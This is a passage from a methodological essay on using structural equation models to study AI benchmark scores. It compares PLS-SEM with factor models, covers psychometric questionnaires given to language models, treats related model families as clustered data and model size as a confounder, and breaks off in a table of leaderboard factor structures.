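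These are good reasons to doubt factor models, but the failure of a factor model is not evidence that a concept is a composite. Henseler and colleagues propose using the factor model if both models fit, using a composite method such as PLS-SEM if only the composite model fits, and interpreting neither if both fail. The contaminated refusal test is a counterexample to this rule. Two common factors generated those scores, yet only the composite model fits, because R1 measures both factors. A researcher who followed the rule would use PLS-SEM, which gives the contaminated test the most weight.

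In *Rejoinder*, Rönkkö and colleagues argue that researchers should use theory to choose between factors and composites before they pick a method. They recommend factor models as the first option if the theory concerns something that can't be observed directly. If researchers have good reason to use composites, they should compare PLS-SEM with simpler composites such as sum scores. Rönkkö and colleagues say that almost no published PLS-SEM study justifies using composites. A developer who calls an average "overall safety" could justify it by publishing the definition, but saying that the average reveals how strongly a model tends to refuse is a claim about a factor.

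### The cost of choosing wrongly

Sarstedt and colleagues compared the consequences of each mistake. They simulated 72,000 data sets from common factors and 36,000 from composites, and analyzed all of them with three methods. The true paths ranged from 0 to 0.5. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated paths.

| Method | Data from common factors | Data from composites |
|---|---|---|
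| PLS-SEM | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Covariance-based SEM | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Consistent PLS | 0.07 | 3.70 |

The error of covariance-based SEM on composite data was about 11 times that of PLS-SEM on factor data. Sarstedt and colleagues conclude that PLS-SEM is safer when researchers don't know which kind of data they have.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks. The average error of 0.76 is larger than any of the true paths, and researchers would usually notice results that bad. In 32 of the 40 conditions with composite data, covariance-based SEM reached a solution in fewer than half of the runs, probably because the simulated indicators hardly correlated. In one condition, each composite was the sum of four indicators with weights of 0.40. If the indicators and composites are standardized, the indicators correlate at 0.19 on average. A factor model treats the rest of their variance as error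 and corrects for it, which would turn a true correlation of 0.5 between two such composites into an impossible 1.04. Few researchers would expect indicators that correlate so weakly to share a factor.

PLS-SEM's error also persists in large samples, which its average does not show. With factor loadings of 0.5 and 10,000 cases, its error was still 0.11, compared with 0.01 for covariance-based SEM. Guenther and colleagues cite a later, more comprehensive simulation in which using covariance-based SEM on composites was nearly twice as inaccurate as using PLS-SEM on factors. This still favours PLS-SEM, but by much less than a factor of 11.

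When the indicators cause the construct, a factor model can fit badly, as Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) warned in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver*. More troubling, a misused factor model can severely distort the relations between constructs even when it fits perfectly, as *Worse Than Measurement Error* (2020) shows with hypothetical examples and a reanalysis of real data.

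The six-test table is such a case. Suppose that refusal and honesty are by definition the sums of their three tests, and that the tests contain no error. The true correlation between them is then 0.188. A factor model gives 0.30, which is 59% too high, because it corrects for measurement error that isn't there. If the two factors exist, 0.30 is correct and the sums' correlation of 0.188 is 37% too low. The factor model and the composite model both fit all 15 correlations exactly, so no amount of data of this kind could show which number is right.

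The overestimate can be much larger when the parts correlate weakly. If k parts correlate at r, the factor model multiplies the sum's true correlation with an outside variable by

√[(1 + (k − 1)r) / (kr)]

With three parts, the multiplier is 1.26 if the parts correlate at 0.36 and 2 if they correlate at 0.1. A developer who fitted a factor model to an index of loosely related safety scores could therefore double the index's apparent relation to an outcome.

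### What it means for an index to exist

An index defined by a formula exists as soon as someone calculates it. Borsboom's account of validity uses a much stronger sense of "exists". Borsboom and colleagues argue that latent variable models only make sense if the variable is real and not just a convenient summary of the data. A tendency to refuse would exist in this stronger sense if it influenced responses whether or not anyone had written a benchmark, whereas the average of three benchmark scores doesn't influence responses.

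Anyone who defines an index has to justify the choice of parts and their weights, and each part has to measure what it is named for. Adding a benchmark for cyberattacks to a safety index would change what the index means, so scores from before and after would not be comparable. Schuberth, Henseler and Dijkstra say that their method is suited to testing whether something people have designed is useful, rather than whether a concept exists.

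Researchers can also test whether an index's total carries all the information in its parts that matters for other variables. Schuberth, Schamberger and colleagues (2025) show in *The Sum Score Model* how to do this by including a plain sum in a structural equation model. Their example of a suitable construct is job satisfaction, understood as the sum of aspects such as salary, security and social contacts.

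Fixing the weights in advance makes the model easier to contradict. With equal weights, each part must relate to outside variables in proportion to its covariance with the sum. For the refusal tests with the contaminated R1, these covariances are 1 + 2 × 0.414 = 1.83 for R1 and 1 + 0.414 + 0.36 = 1.77 for R2 and R3. R1 should therefore correlate with the knowledge tests about 3% more strongly than R2 and R3, but its correlation is 2.67 times as high. A composite with free weights could adapt to this pattern, so it fitted perfectly. The equally weighted sum does not fit, and from this the developer would learn that the parts differ in a way the average does not show.

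### Models that fit equally well

Factor models have more restrictions, so passing a test of fit is stronger evidence for them. It still can't prove that the factors exist, because models with different causal structures can imply the same correlations (statisticians call these equivalent models).

In Peng and Lai's diagram, for example, even if the restriction had held, it would not have confirmed that trust improves performance and performance improves satisfaction. The same product rule follows if satisfaction improves performance and performance improves trust, or if performance affects both of the others. No test of fit can distinguish these three accounts, although they imply different actions for a manager.

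The six tests have the same ambiguity. The correlation of 0.3 between the factors may arise because refusal makes models more honest, because honesty makes them refuse more, or because some general effect of safety training influences both. All three explanations imply the same correlation table.

The factors may not exist. Suppose there is no single tendency to refuse, only a large pool of small, independent habits, such as recognizing a particular poison or seeing through a particular kind of role-play. Each refusal test adds up a random 36% of these habits. Any two refusal tests then have 36% of their habits in common and correlate at 0.36. The honesty tests draw on a second pool of the same size in the same way, and 30% of the habits in each pool belong to both. A refusal test and an honesty test then correlate at 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108. These are exactly the correlations that the two-factor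 model implies, so every test of fit would give the same result whether or not there is a single tendency to refuse.

An experiment could provide better evidence than another fit test. A researcher could train a model to refuse less often, using requests unlike those in any of the three tests. If one tendency drives all the scores, they should fall together, but if the scores depend on separate habits, they should fall only where the training changed the habits behind them.

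## What counts as a case when the subjects are AI models

The six-test example assumed many independent AI models, which real datasets seldom contain. A row of data may represent a run of one model, a person, or one of several closely related models. PLS-SEM software treats all these rows alike, although they support different conclusions.

### PLS-SEM on 500 runs of one model

The online shopping study by Li and colleagues applied PLS-SEM to language models' own answers. It used the technology acceptance model, a theory from the 1980s that people accept a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. The questionnaire had 13 statements about shopping on Amazon, each rated from 1 to 7. Five were about the usefulness of product recommendations, four about their ease of use, and four about the intention to buy from Amazon again.

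Li and colleagues analyzed each model's runs separately and did the same for the people's answers. Newer models have since replaced all four.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings, usefulness | 0.89–0.92 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Loadings, ease of use | 0.85–0.90 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.64–0.76 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Loadings, intention | 0.80–0.88 | 0.87–0.91 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.78–0.85 |
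| Path from usefulness to intention | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Path from ease of use to intention | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| R² of intention | 18.4% | 44.3% | 19.7% | 37.3% | 59.9% |

They concluded that the answers generally met the criteria for convergent, discriminant, predictive and external validity. The exception was LLaMA-2, which failed on convergent validity. They also concluded that GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 had better validity than their predecessors.

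The test of external validity was easy to pass because Li and colleagues counted a model as matching people if both paths were positive and statistically significant. In the human data, ease of use had about three times the effect of usefulness, but in all four models usefulness had the larger effect. A retailer who surveyed GPT-4o instead of customers would therefore prioritize usefulness when ease of use had the larger effect on customers. Sühr and colleagues criticize comparisons of this kind because even a mistaken theory could easily pass them.

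### Recalculating the published tables

The figures in this part are recalculations from the tables that Li and colleagues published, not results they reported.

Subtracting the excess that PLS-SEM adds to average variance extracted (AVE) leaves roughly the average correlation between a construct's questions.

| AVE, reported → recalculated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
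| Usefulness | 0.81 → 0.76 | 0.86 → 0.83 | 0.52 → 0.40 | 0.73 → 0.66 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Ease of use | 0.77 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.73 | 0.51 → 0.35 | 0.70 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.60 |
| Intention | 0.70 → 0.60 | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.36 → 0.15 | 0.62 → 0.49 | 0.67 → 0.56 |

After the correction, LLaMA-2 fails the 0.50 threshold on all three constructs instead of one, and LLaMA-3 narrowly fails on intention. The other models still pass easily, so inflated loadings can't explain their results.

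The tables also contain errors. LLaMA-2's intention questions correlate at only about 0.15, which implies a Cronbach's alpha of 0.41, exactly as reported. But the reported composite reliability is 0.90. The published loadings of 0.68, 0.66, 0.56 and 0.48 give

2.38² / (2.38² + 2.56) = 0.69

which is just below the pass mark of 0.70. For people, the reported alpha for usefulness is 0.83, but loadings that high imply about 0.94.

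The construct labels in the correlation tables appear to be in the wrong order. The tables list usefulness, ease of use and intention, but the square roots of AVE on the diagonal fit the order ease of use, intention, usefulness. That order is alphabetical if the constructs are abbreviated as EOU, PI and PU, so someone probably mislabelled the software's output. The correlations for people imply an R² of 30% with the printed labels, but reordering the labels gives an R² of 60% and paths of 0.22 and 0.64, which almost exactly match the published results. The same change reproduces the paths and R² for all four models to within about 0.02.

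This doesn't change the Fornell-Larcker results, but it shows that discriminant validity is weakest between ease of use and intention in the human data. The two correlate at 0.75, and dividing that by the square root of the product of their alphas gives about 0.89, above the stricter HTMT limit of 0.85.

### High loadings without an attitude

The more serious problem is where the differences between runs came from. After the random opening answer, the remaining questions came in random order, and for each one the procedure took the likeliest answer given the conversation so far:

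answer = the value of a that maximizes P(a | question, earlier answers)

There are only 13 × 7 = 91 possible openings. If the model always returns its most likely answer, the 500 runs differ only in the opening and the order of the questions. GPT-4o's answers hardly varied without this procedure, so the questionnaire detected a range of attitudes to shopping that the procedure had created, not one that was already there.

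A simple invented program shows the effect of staying consistent with earlier answers. The program has no attitude to shopping and gives the same answer to every question on a topic. When it reaches a new topic, it repeats the opening answer in 60% of runs and picks a new answer at random in the rest. Every loading and every AVE is then 1, and the three topics correlate at about 0.5. The paths to intention are 0.36 from usefulness and 0.32 from ease of use, with an R² of 35%. With 500 runs, the program would meet all of Li and colleagues' criteria, even though its runs differ only by chance.

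The program does have to recognize which questions belong to the same topic. Li and colleagues describe their aim as evaluating "psychological reasoning", which includes understanding how questions relate to constructs. Their results are reasonable evidence that GPT-4o groups these questions much as people do, and more consistently than LLaMA-2. This shows that a model understands a questionnaire, but not that it has the attitude the questionnaire measures. The same would be true of a questionnaire about honesty or obedience.

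One remedy is to ask each question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) did this in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, giving 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and treating each model, rather than each run, as a case. They found a second source of spurious consistency, a tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of the question.

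Their test compares statements worded in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A respondent's trait pushes the two answers apart, while a bias towards high numbers raises both. If the trait has variance T and the bias has variance B, the covariance between the average answers to the two kinds of statement is

B − T

A negative correlation means that the trait dominates, and a positive one means that response bias does. For the five personality traits, the correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82 in nearly 21,000 people and between +0.61 and +0.81 in the language models. The models' correlations stayed positive without the five models that gave the same number for every statement. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% in people. The bias was weaker in proprietary models but did not disappear.

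All 13 of Li and colleagues' statements are worded positively, so a run that produces mostly high ratings whatever the statement scores high on all three constructs. This raises the loadings and the path coefficients. Meyer and colleagues' percentages describe differences between models and may not apply to runs of a single model, but a questionnaire without reversed statements can't show whether they do.

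A further check is to compare answers with behaviour. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) tests whether a model that seems agreeable on a questionnaire also favours agreeable responses in other scenarios. If it doesn't, its consistent answers may come from recognizing the questionnaire's wording. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for tests of sexism, racism and morality, where a model that endorses sexist statements, for example, should also write more sexist reference letters. According to Sühr and colleagues, the tests did not predict behaviour well enough to be considered valid for language models.

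### What a larger number of runs can establish

The 500 runs in each dataset also come from a single model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term pseudoreplication for analyzing such responses as if they came from independent participants. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that runs in separate conversations may be independent draws from a model's possible outputs, but they all depend on the same parameters and training. Treating them as different participants makes the sample seem larger than it is.

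Li and colleagues' significance tests can still show whether another 500 runs of GPT-4o under the same procedure would probably give similar paths, but they can't show what another model would do. The conclusion that better models have better validity is based on only two comparisons, GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3 with LLaMA-2.

Pooling the runs wouldn't solve this. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the design effect, a standard correction for clustered data. If each cluster has n observations that correlate at ρ with one another, the design effect is

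1 + ρ(n − 1)

and dividing the total number of observations by it gives the equivalent number of independent ones. If runs of the same model correlated at only 0.1, the 2,000 runs would be worth 2,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.1) = 39 independent observations for estimating an average across models. At a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth 8.

Researchers can also create simulated respondents whose differences are known in advance. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) drew 500 sets of underlying personality values, kept them fixed and had language models answer the same questionnaire twice for each set. The correlation between the first and second scores averaged between 0.63 and 0.69, depending on the configuration. The study calls this "generative stability" rather than test-retest reliability because nothing about a simulated respondent can change between the two occasions. The cases in this design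 are the 500 sets of values, so the results show how well a model expresses differences that the researchers put in, not what traits the model itself has.

### Language models in place of survey respondents

If language models could stand in for people, researchers could cheaply test a new questionnaire on 500 simulated respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested whether 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could do this. In their data, 263 Lithuanian employees had answered 68 questions about organizational change, engagement and performance at work. They gave each model the profiles of 100 of these employees, including details such as age, role and sector, and asked it to answer as each person would.

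Their analysis used correlations, reliability estimates, factor analysis and regressions, not PLS-SEM. They combined five kinds of similarity to the human data into one score, where 1 is a perfect match. The best model scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89, so sampling alone accounts for part of the model's shortfall. A Gaussian copula, a simple statistical generator with no language model, scored 0.82 when fitted only to the other 163 employees' answers. It reproduces the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers.

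The comparison isn't entirely even, because the copula was fitted to real answers to the questionnaire, while the language models were given only profiles. But it shows that a realistic correlation table reveals little about the respondents, since the copula's answers would do well in a validity analysis even though it has no attitude to work.

The language models' answers were also too coherent. On average, 67% of subscale pairs failed the HTMT check of discriminant validity, compared with 33% in the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore score a model by how close its Cronbach's alpha is to the human value, rather than treating a higher alpha as better. GPT-4o's results in the shopping study look less impressive by that standard, because its alpha was 0.92 for ease of use and 0.91 for intention, compared with 0.86 and 0.83 for people. These high values may reflect the same excess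 coherence, although Li and colleagues interpret values like these as superior validity.

Such answers can lead to false conclusions about how constructs affect one another. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven indirect effects that were not significant in the human data, and four were significant in the simulated answers. In the human data, attitudes to change had an indirect effect of 0.16 on performance through engagement. In the answers simulated by five models, the same effect was between 0.69 and 1.19.

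The models did better on differences between groups. Switching a profile between manager and non-manager shifted the answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, close to the human difference of 0.46. The shift was nearly always in the right direction. A researcher might use such answers to guess which groups will differ before running a real survey.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest two reasons for the excess coherence. A model may reduce a detailed profile to a single trait such as "hardworking", or it may settle on a number early and reuse it for similar questions. The second resembles the consistency built into Li and colleagues' procedure. Both explanations are still hypotheses. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that splitting the questionnaire into separate conversations changed average scores by up to 1.26 standard deviations for one model, but they did not check whether it also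 made the constructs easier to tell apart.

### People who rate an assistant's safety

Surveys of people avoid most of these problems because each row is a different person. However, it is unclear whether people's answers can measure a property of an AI system.

*Explainability, Safety Cues, and Trust in GenAI Advisors* (2025) used PLS-SEM on answers from 365 adults in the European Union. One of its constructs was "perceived safety/guardrails", with four statements:

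- The assistant made it clear what it would and would not do.
- I felt that safeguards were in place to prevent harmful advice.
- The assistant warned about limitations when appropriate.
- I was informed about policy or safety rules relevant to my use.

The path coefficient from this construct to the intention to use such assistants was 0.133, with a standard error of 0.053. The reported p-value of 0.006 is one-tailed, so the usual two-tailed value would be about 0.012. The construct also had an indirect effect of 0.058 through trust. Perceived transparency had a much stronger direct effect of 0.386.

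These data are the right kind to support a claim about perception, namely that people who notice safeguards are somewhat more willing to use an assistant. The claim is still open to doubt because all the answers came from one questionnaire at one time, and the study warns against reading the paths as causal.

The answers can't validate a measure of how safe the assistants were. Three of the four statements are about what an assistant communicated, and the other is about what the respondent felt. An assistant that displays a prominent warning and then gives dangerous advice could score well on all of them. A respondent who asks only for recipes doesn't see how the assistant responds to a request for a weapon.

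Even with better statements, the study's design would prevent it from measuring the assistants' safety. Respondents recalled their use of AI assistants over the previous year, and the analysis did not compare named systems. If they had all used the same assistant, its actual safety would be the same in every row of the data and couldn't explain any difference between respondents. The four statements could still have high loadings, because some people are more trusting or pay more attention to warnings. This would fail Borsboom's condition, because an attribute that doesn't vary can't cause variation in the scores.

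To connect perception with safety, researchers would need many people to rate each of many named assistants. They could then compare each assistant's average rating with how often it gives harmful advice in independent tests. The cases in that comparison would be the assistants, so a survey of 365 people about ten assistants would have ten cases.

The trust scale shows how statistical criteria can change what a construct means. The study dropped one of its four trust statements, "I feel confident relying on such assistants for tasks I care about", because its loading was below 0.50. The other three are about whether assistants are reliable, are accurate and act in the user's interest. The dropped statement may be the most important one for safety, since people come to harm when they rely on bad advice. Its low loading may mean that relying on an assistant differs from having a good opinion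 of it, which would be a reason to measure reliance separately.

### Benchmark data and families of models

The AI models in a benchmark study are not a random sample, and Kearns doubts whether language models form a population in the statistical sense. Developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the set of available models changes so fast that a factor found one year may not appear in the next year's models.

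Models are also related to one another, because developers reuse training data and safety methods, and anyone can fine-tune an open model and publish the result under a new name. The public leaderboard that Kearns used had 4,576 models but only 64 distinct architectures. In an earlier study of the same leaderboard, Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates.

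Suppose a developer has refusal and honesty scores for 134 models that come from families of eight. Within a family, the refusal scores correlate at 0.6, and so do the honesty scores. For a correlation between the two, the design effect uses the product of these figures, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because a family distorts the result only to the extent that its members resemble each other on both scores. The equivalent number of independent models is

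134 / (1 + 7 × 0.36) = 38

If refusal and honesty are unrelated, the sample correlation then has a standard deviation of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for 134 independent models. A test that ignores the families would treat any correlation above about 0.17 as significant, so it would produce a false positive in roughly 30% of samples instead of 5%.

The usual bootstrap in PLS-SEM has the same weakness because it resamples rows as if they were independent. A fine-tuned copy of a model counts as new evidence, and its accidental correlations enter the weights a second time. Testing predictions on new cases is also less informative if one copy is in the estimation data and another is in the test data. Researchers can instead resample or hold out whole model families. They can also keep one model per family, which loses some information but is easy to explain.

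These remedies need enough families. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual corrections to standard errors. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test at the 5% level gives false positives 8–12% of the time. The 134 models belong to about 17 families, so even a corrected test would give too many false positives.

Very large datasets have the same problem. Kearns analyzed 4,395 models from 64 architectures on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and reports that every correlation between tasks was significant because the sample was so large. The weakest was 0.11. If the models were spread evenly over the architectures and correlated at 0.6 within each, they would be equivalent to about 173 independent models, and a correlation of 0.11 would not be significant. The real number could be higher or lower, because one architecture can include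 models of very different sizes from many developers. Most of the correlations Kearns found were much stronger and would still be significant after this correction.

### Model size as a common cause

Removing near-duplicates doesn't remove the influence of model size, which affects unrelated models too. Suppose three refusal tests have nothing in common except that larger models do better on each, with a correlation of 0.6 between size and score. The tests then correlate with one another at 0.36, as in the six-test example. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, with size as the factor.

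Model size can also make two constructs correlate. The refusal and honesty factors in the example correlate at 0.3. If size correlated at 0.55 with each of them, it would account for the whole correlation, since 0.55² ≈ 0.30. An analysis that controlled for size would then find no remaining correlation between refusal and honesty.

Kearns found that the average correlation between the 19 reasoning tasks was 0.64, and that it fell to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remains. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and the models' scores on that factor were related to size.

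Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities" model that treats size as a cause of the factors. For each factor,

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + residual

and the capabilities in turn explain the task scores, with separate error for each task. The model also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, because accuracy can't fall much below guessing or rise above 100%. In this model the dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size.

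The results only partly support this conclusion. Kearns also fitted a model with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve had already broken up the dominant factor before size was added. Two indices that penalize complexity were better with size included, but the ordinary measures of fit were slightly better without it. The structured model predicted held-out tasks better than a rival based on principal components (composites chosen to capture as much variance as possible) on 12 of 19 tasks. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the rival, but the difference was not statistically significant.

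Including size as a cause also doesn't remove it from the capability scores. In the structured model, size still explained 38% to 55% of the variance in each of the three main factors. To compare models as if they were the same size, a researcher would have to use the residuals instead.

Whether to adjust for model size depends on the claim. If larger models refuse more harmful requests because they recognize more of them, the difference is real, and a regulator who wants to know which model refuses more should not adjust for size. But if a developer claims that a new training method improves refusal, or that refusal and honesty share a cause other than scale, size is a rival explanation and the analysis has to include it. This is easier for open models, since developers often don't publish the size of proprietary ones. Even when the number of parameters is known, controlling for it may not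 fully control for scale, because two models of the same size can differ in how much data and computation went into their training.

BIG-Bench Hard contains no safety tests, so Kearns's percentages can't be applied to refusal or honesty. Safety training could make a small model refuse more often than a large one. Size would then matter less, and the developer's training method could become the main common cause.

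## Covariance-based and Bayesian structural equation models

Kearns could treat model size as a separate cause because a factor model has an equation for each score, which can include every cause the researcher names. Covariance-based SEM fits these equations and checks them against the data. Bayesian SEM fits the same equations but combines the data with assumptions the researcher states beforehand. Bayesian SEM is therefore a way of estimating a model, not a third kind of model, as *Covariance-Based Structural Equation Modeling in Small-Sample Settings with p > n* (2026) points out.

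### From loadings to correlations

For several factors at once, the factor equation implies a whole table of correlations:

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ

Λ holds the loadings, with one row per test and one column per factor. Φ holds the correlations between the factors, Θ holds the error variances, and the superscript T swaps the rows and columns of Λ.

In the six-test example, each refusal test has the row (0.6, 0) in Λ and each honesty test has the row (0, 0.6). Φ has ones on its diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere. Θ has 0.64 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the model assumes the errors are unrelated. Multiplying Λ by Φ turns a refusal test's row into (0.6, 0.18), where 0.18 is the test's indirect link to honesty. Multiplying again by the loadings gives the test a covariance of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with another refusal test and 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108 with an honesty test. Θ then adds the error variance to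 the diagonal.

| Σ | R1 | R2 | R3 | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.36 + 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| R2 | 0.36 | 0.36 + 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| R3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 + 0.64 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| H1 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.36 + 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| H2 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.36 | 0.36 + 0.64 | 0.36 |
| H3 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 + 0.64 |

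An analyst works in the other direction, from an observed table S to the unknown loadings. The program tries some values, calculates Σ, compares it with S and adjusts the values until the two are as close as possible. Maximum likelihood measures the distance by

F = ln|Σ| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − ln|S| − p

where p is the number of indicators, |Σ| is the determinant of Σ, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. F is zero when Σ equals S and positive otherwise. For the six tests, it reaches zero at loadings of 0.6 and a factor correlation of 0.3, which are the true values. PLS-SEM gave 0.76 and 0.188.

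The improvement comes from Θ, which gives error its own term in the equation, so error neither inflates the loadings nor weakens the correlation between the factors. Goodhue and colleagues left covariance-based SEM out of their simulations because its path estimates aren't systematically distorted by measurement error or capitalization on chance. PLS-SEM users don't need a new program, since SmartPLS now includes a covariance-based module, which Hair, Babin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Covariance-based structural equation modeling (CB-SEM)*.

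### What the fit statistics measure

The statistic T is F multiplied by one less than the number of cases. If the model is correct, T follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, with degrees of freedom (df) equal to the number of testable restrictions. The two-factor model has eight, so if it is correct, T would exceed 15.5 in 5% of samples.

Because T grows with the sample, researchers also report indices that are meant to show how large the misfit is. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) spreads the misfit over the restrictions:

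RMSEA = √[(T − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

where N is the number of cases. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much of the misfit of a baseline model, in which no indicators correlate at all, the researcher's model removes:

CFI = 1 − (T − df) / (T₀ − df₀)

where T₀ and df₀ belong to the baseline. Both formulas treat a negative difference as zero. The third common index, SRMR, is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the implied one. Common cutoffs are at most 0.06 for RMSEA, at least 0.95 for CFI and at most 0.08 for SRMR.

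The two flawed versions of the six tests show how much these cutoffs can miss. R1 and H1 share a prompt template in one version, while in the other R1 also measures the capability behind the three knowledge tests. The factors correlate at 0.30 in both. The table shows the approximate results of fitting the ordinary two-factor model, which accounts for neither flaw.

| | Shared template | Contaminated R1 |
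|---|---|---|
| Estimated correlation between the factors | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| CFI | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| RMSEA | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| SRMR | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Chance that the chi-square test rejects the model with 81 cases | 9% | 18% |
| Cases needed to reject it 80% of the time | About 1,000 | About 400 |

The template does little harm and none of the fit indices detect it, but the contamination is much worse. R1 has no direct loading on capability in the model, so the only way to fit its strong correlations with the knowledge tests is to raise its loading on refusal and the correlation between the factors. The estimated factor correlation, 0.52, is further from the truth than the 0.344 from PLS-SEM, because attenuation happens to pull the PLS-SEM estimate back down. Yet CFI and SRMR both meet their cutoffs, and RMSEA only just misses its cutoff. A researcher who treated the cutoffs as proof that the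 model is correct could publish a badly wrong correlation between refusal and knowledge.

In covariance-based SEM, the analyst can correct this problem by allowing R1 to load on both factors. The model then fits perfectly and gives an estimate of 0.30. Programs help to find such omissions by calculating modification indices, each of which estimates how far T would fall if the analyst freed one parameter fixed at zero. In a small sample, the largest index may reflect a chance correlation, so the analyst should confirm the revised model on new data.

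### Pass/fail items

Many benchmarks record only whether an AI model passed each item, and ordinary correlations between such items depend on how hard the items are. Suppose a model passes each of two items when its underlying continuous tendency on that item exceeds a threshold, and the two tendencies correlate at 0.36. The pass/fail scores then correlate at 0.23 if half of the models pass each item, but at only 0.13 if 95% do. An ordinary factor analysis could therefore put easy and hard items on separate factors, and a researcher could mistake the difference in difficulty for a second construct.

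The usual remedy is the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates the correlation between the underlying tendencies from the counts of models that pass both items, one or neither. The program then fits Σ to the tetrachoric correlations by weighted least squares:

F = Σ (observed − implied)² / v

Here the summation sign runs over all pairs of items, and v is the sampling variance of each correlation, so the more precise correlations count for more. (This version, which ignores the covariances between the estimates, is called diagonally weighted least squares.)

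The method needs enough failures to estimate the correlations between items. With 81 AI models and two items that 95% of them pass, fewer than one model would be expected to fail both. The tetrachoric correlation would then depend mainly on whether the sample happened to include such a model. This is a drawback for safety benchmarks that most models pass.

### When estimation breaks down

Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. With only the three refusal tests and 53 AI models, each sample correlation typically differs from the true value of 0.36 by about 0.12. If R1 correlates at 0.50 with each of the other two tests, and they correlate at 0.24 with each other, the squared loading of R1 is 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.24 = 1.04, so its error variance would have to be −0.04. Statisticians call this a Heywood case.

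*Maximum softly penalised likelihood in factor analysis* (2025) cites a large simulation study by Cooperman and Waller that ranked the causes of Heywood cases. The number of items per factor mattered most, followed by whether the researcher had fitted the right number of factors, then sample size, then the pattern of loadings. For a developer with three refusal benchmarks, adding benchmarks may therefore help more than adding AI models. A penalty that keeps the estimates away from the boundary also helps, but it doesn't show whether a Heywood case came from chance or from a wrong model.

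Sometimes the program finds no solution. If there are at least as many indicators as cases, the determinant of the sample covariance matrix S is zero and ln|S| does not exist, so the usual formula cannot be computed and estimation cannot start. With Khan and Hadfield-Menell's sample of 13 AI models, this would happen once there were 13 indicators.

Larger samples can still be small relative to the model. In *Dangers of the Defaults*, Smid and Winter (2020) count cases per unknown parameter and suggest that a ratio of two is very small. Their example has three factors and fifteen items, which makes 48 parameters, so 100 cases give a ratio of 2.08. The six-test model has 19 parameters if the test means are included. Its ratio would be 2.8 with the 53 AI models that Desai and colleagues compared, and 4.3 with the 81 in the refusal audit by Stewart and colleagues.

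### Six structures for one leaderboard

Public leaderboards of open models are among the few sources with thousands of cases. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used 4,287 models submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard by March 2025. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, two kinds of reasoning and instruction following, but none tests safety.

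The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 items, too many for one factor analysis. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew a small random set of items from each benchmark, fitted six factor structures to the set, and repeated this 400 times. They estimated the models with diagonally weighted least squares on tetrachoric correlations and with a method from item response theory that uses the full pattern of answers.

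In the preferred structure, called a bifactor model, each item depends on a general factor shared by all the benchmarks and on a specific factor for its own benchmark:

y* = λ₁G + λ₂S + e

where y* is the underlying tendency to answer the item correctly, G is the general factor and S the specific one. None of these factors correlate with one another. The table gives average fit from weighted least squares. The last column is the area under the curve (AUC) for answers held out of the estimation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

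| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated benchmark factors | 0.090 | 0.344 | 0.215 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.059 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.90 |
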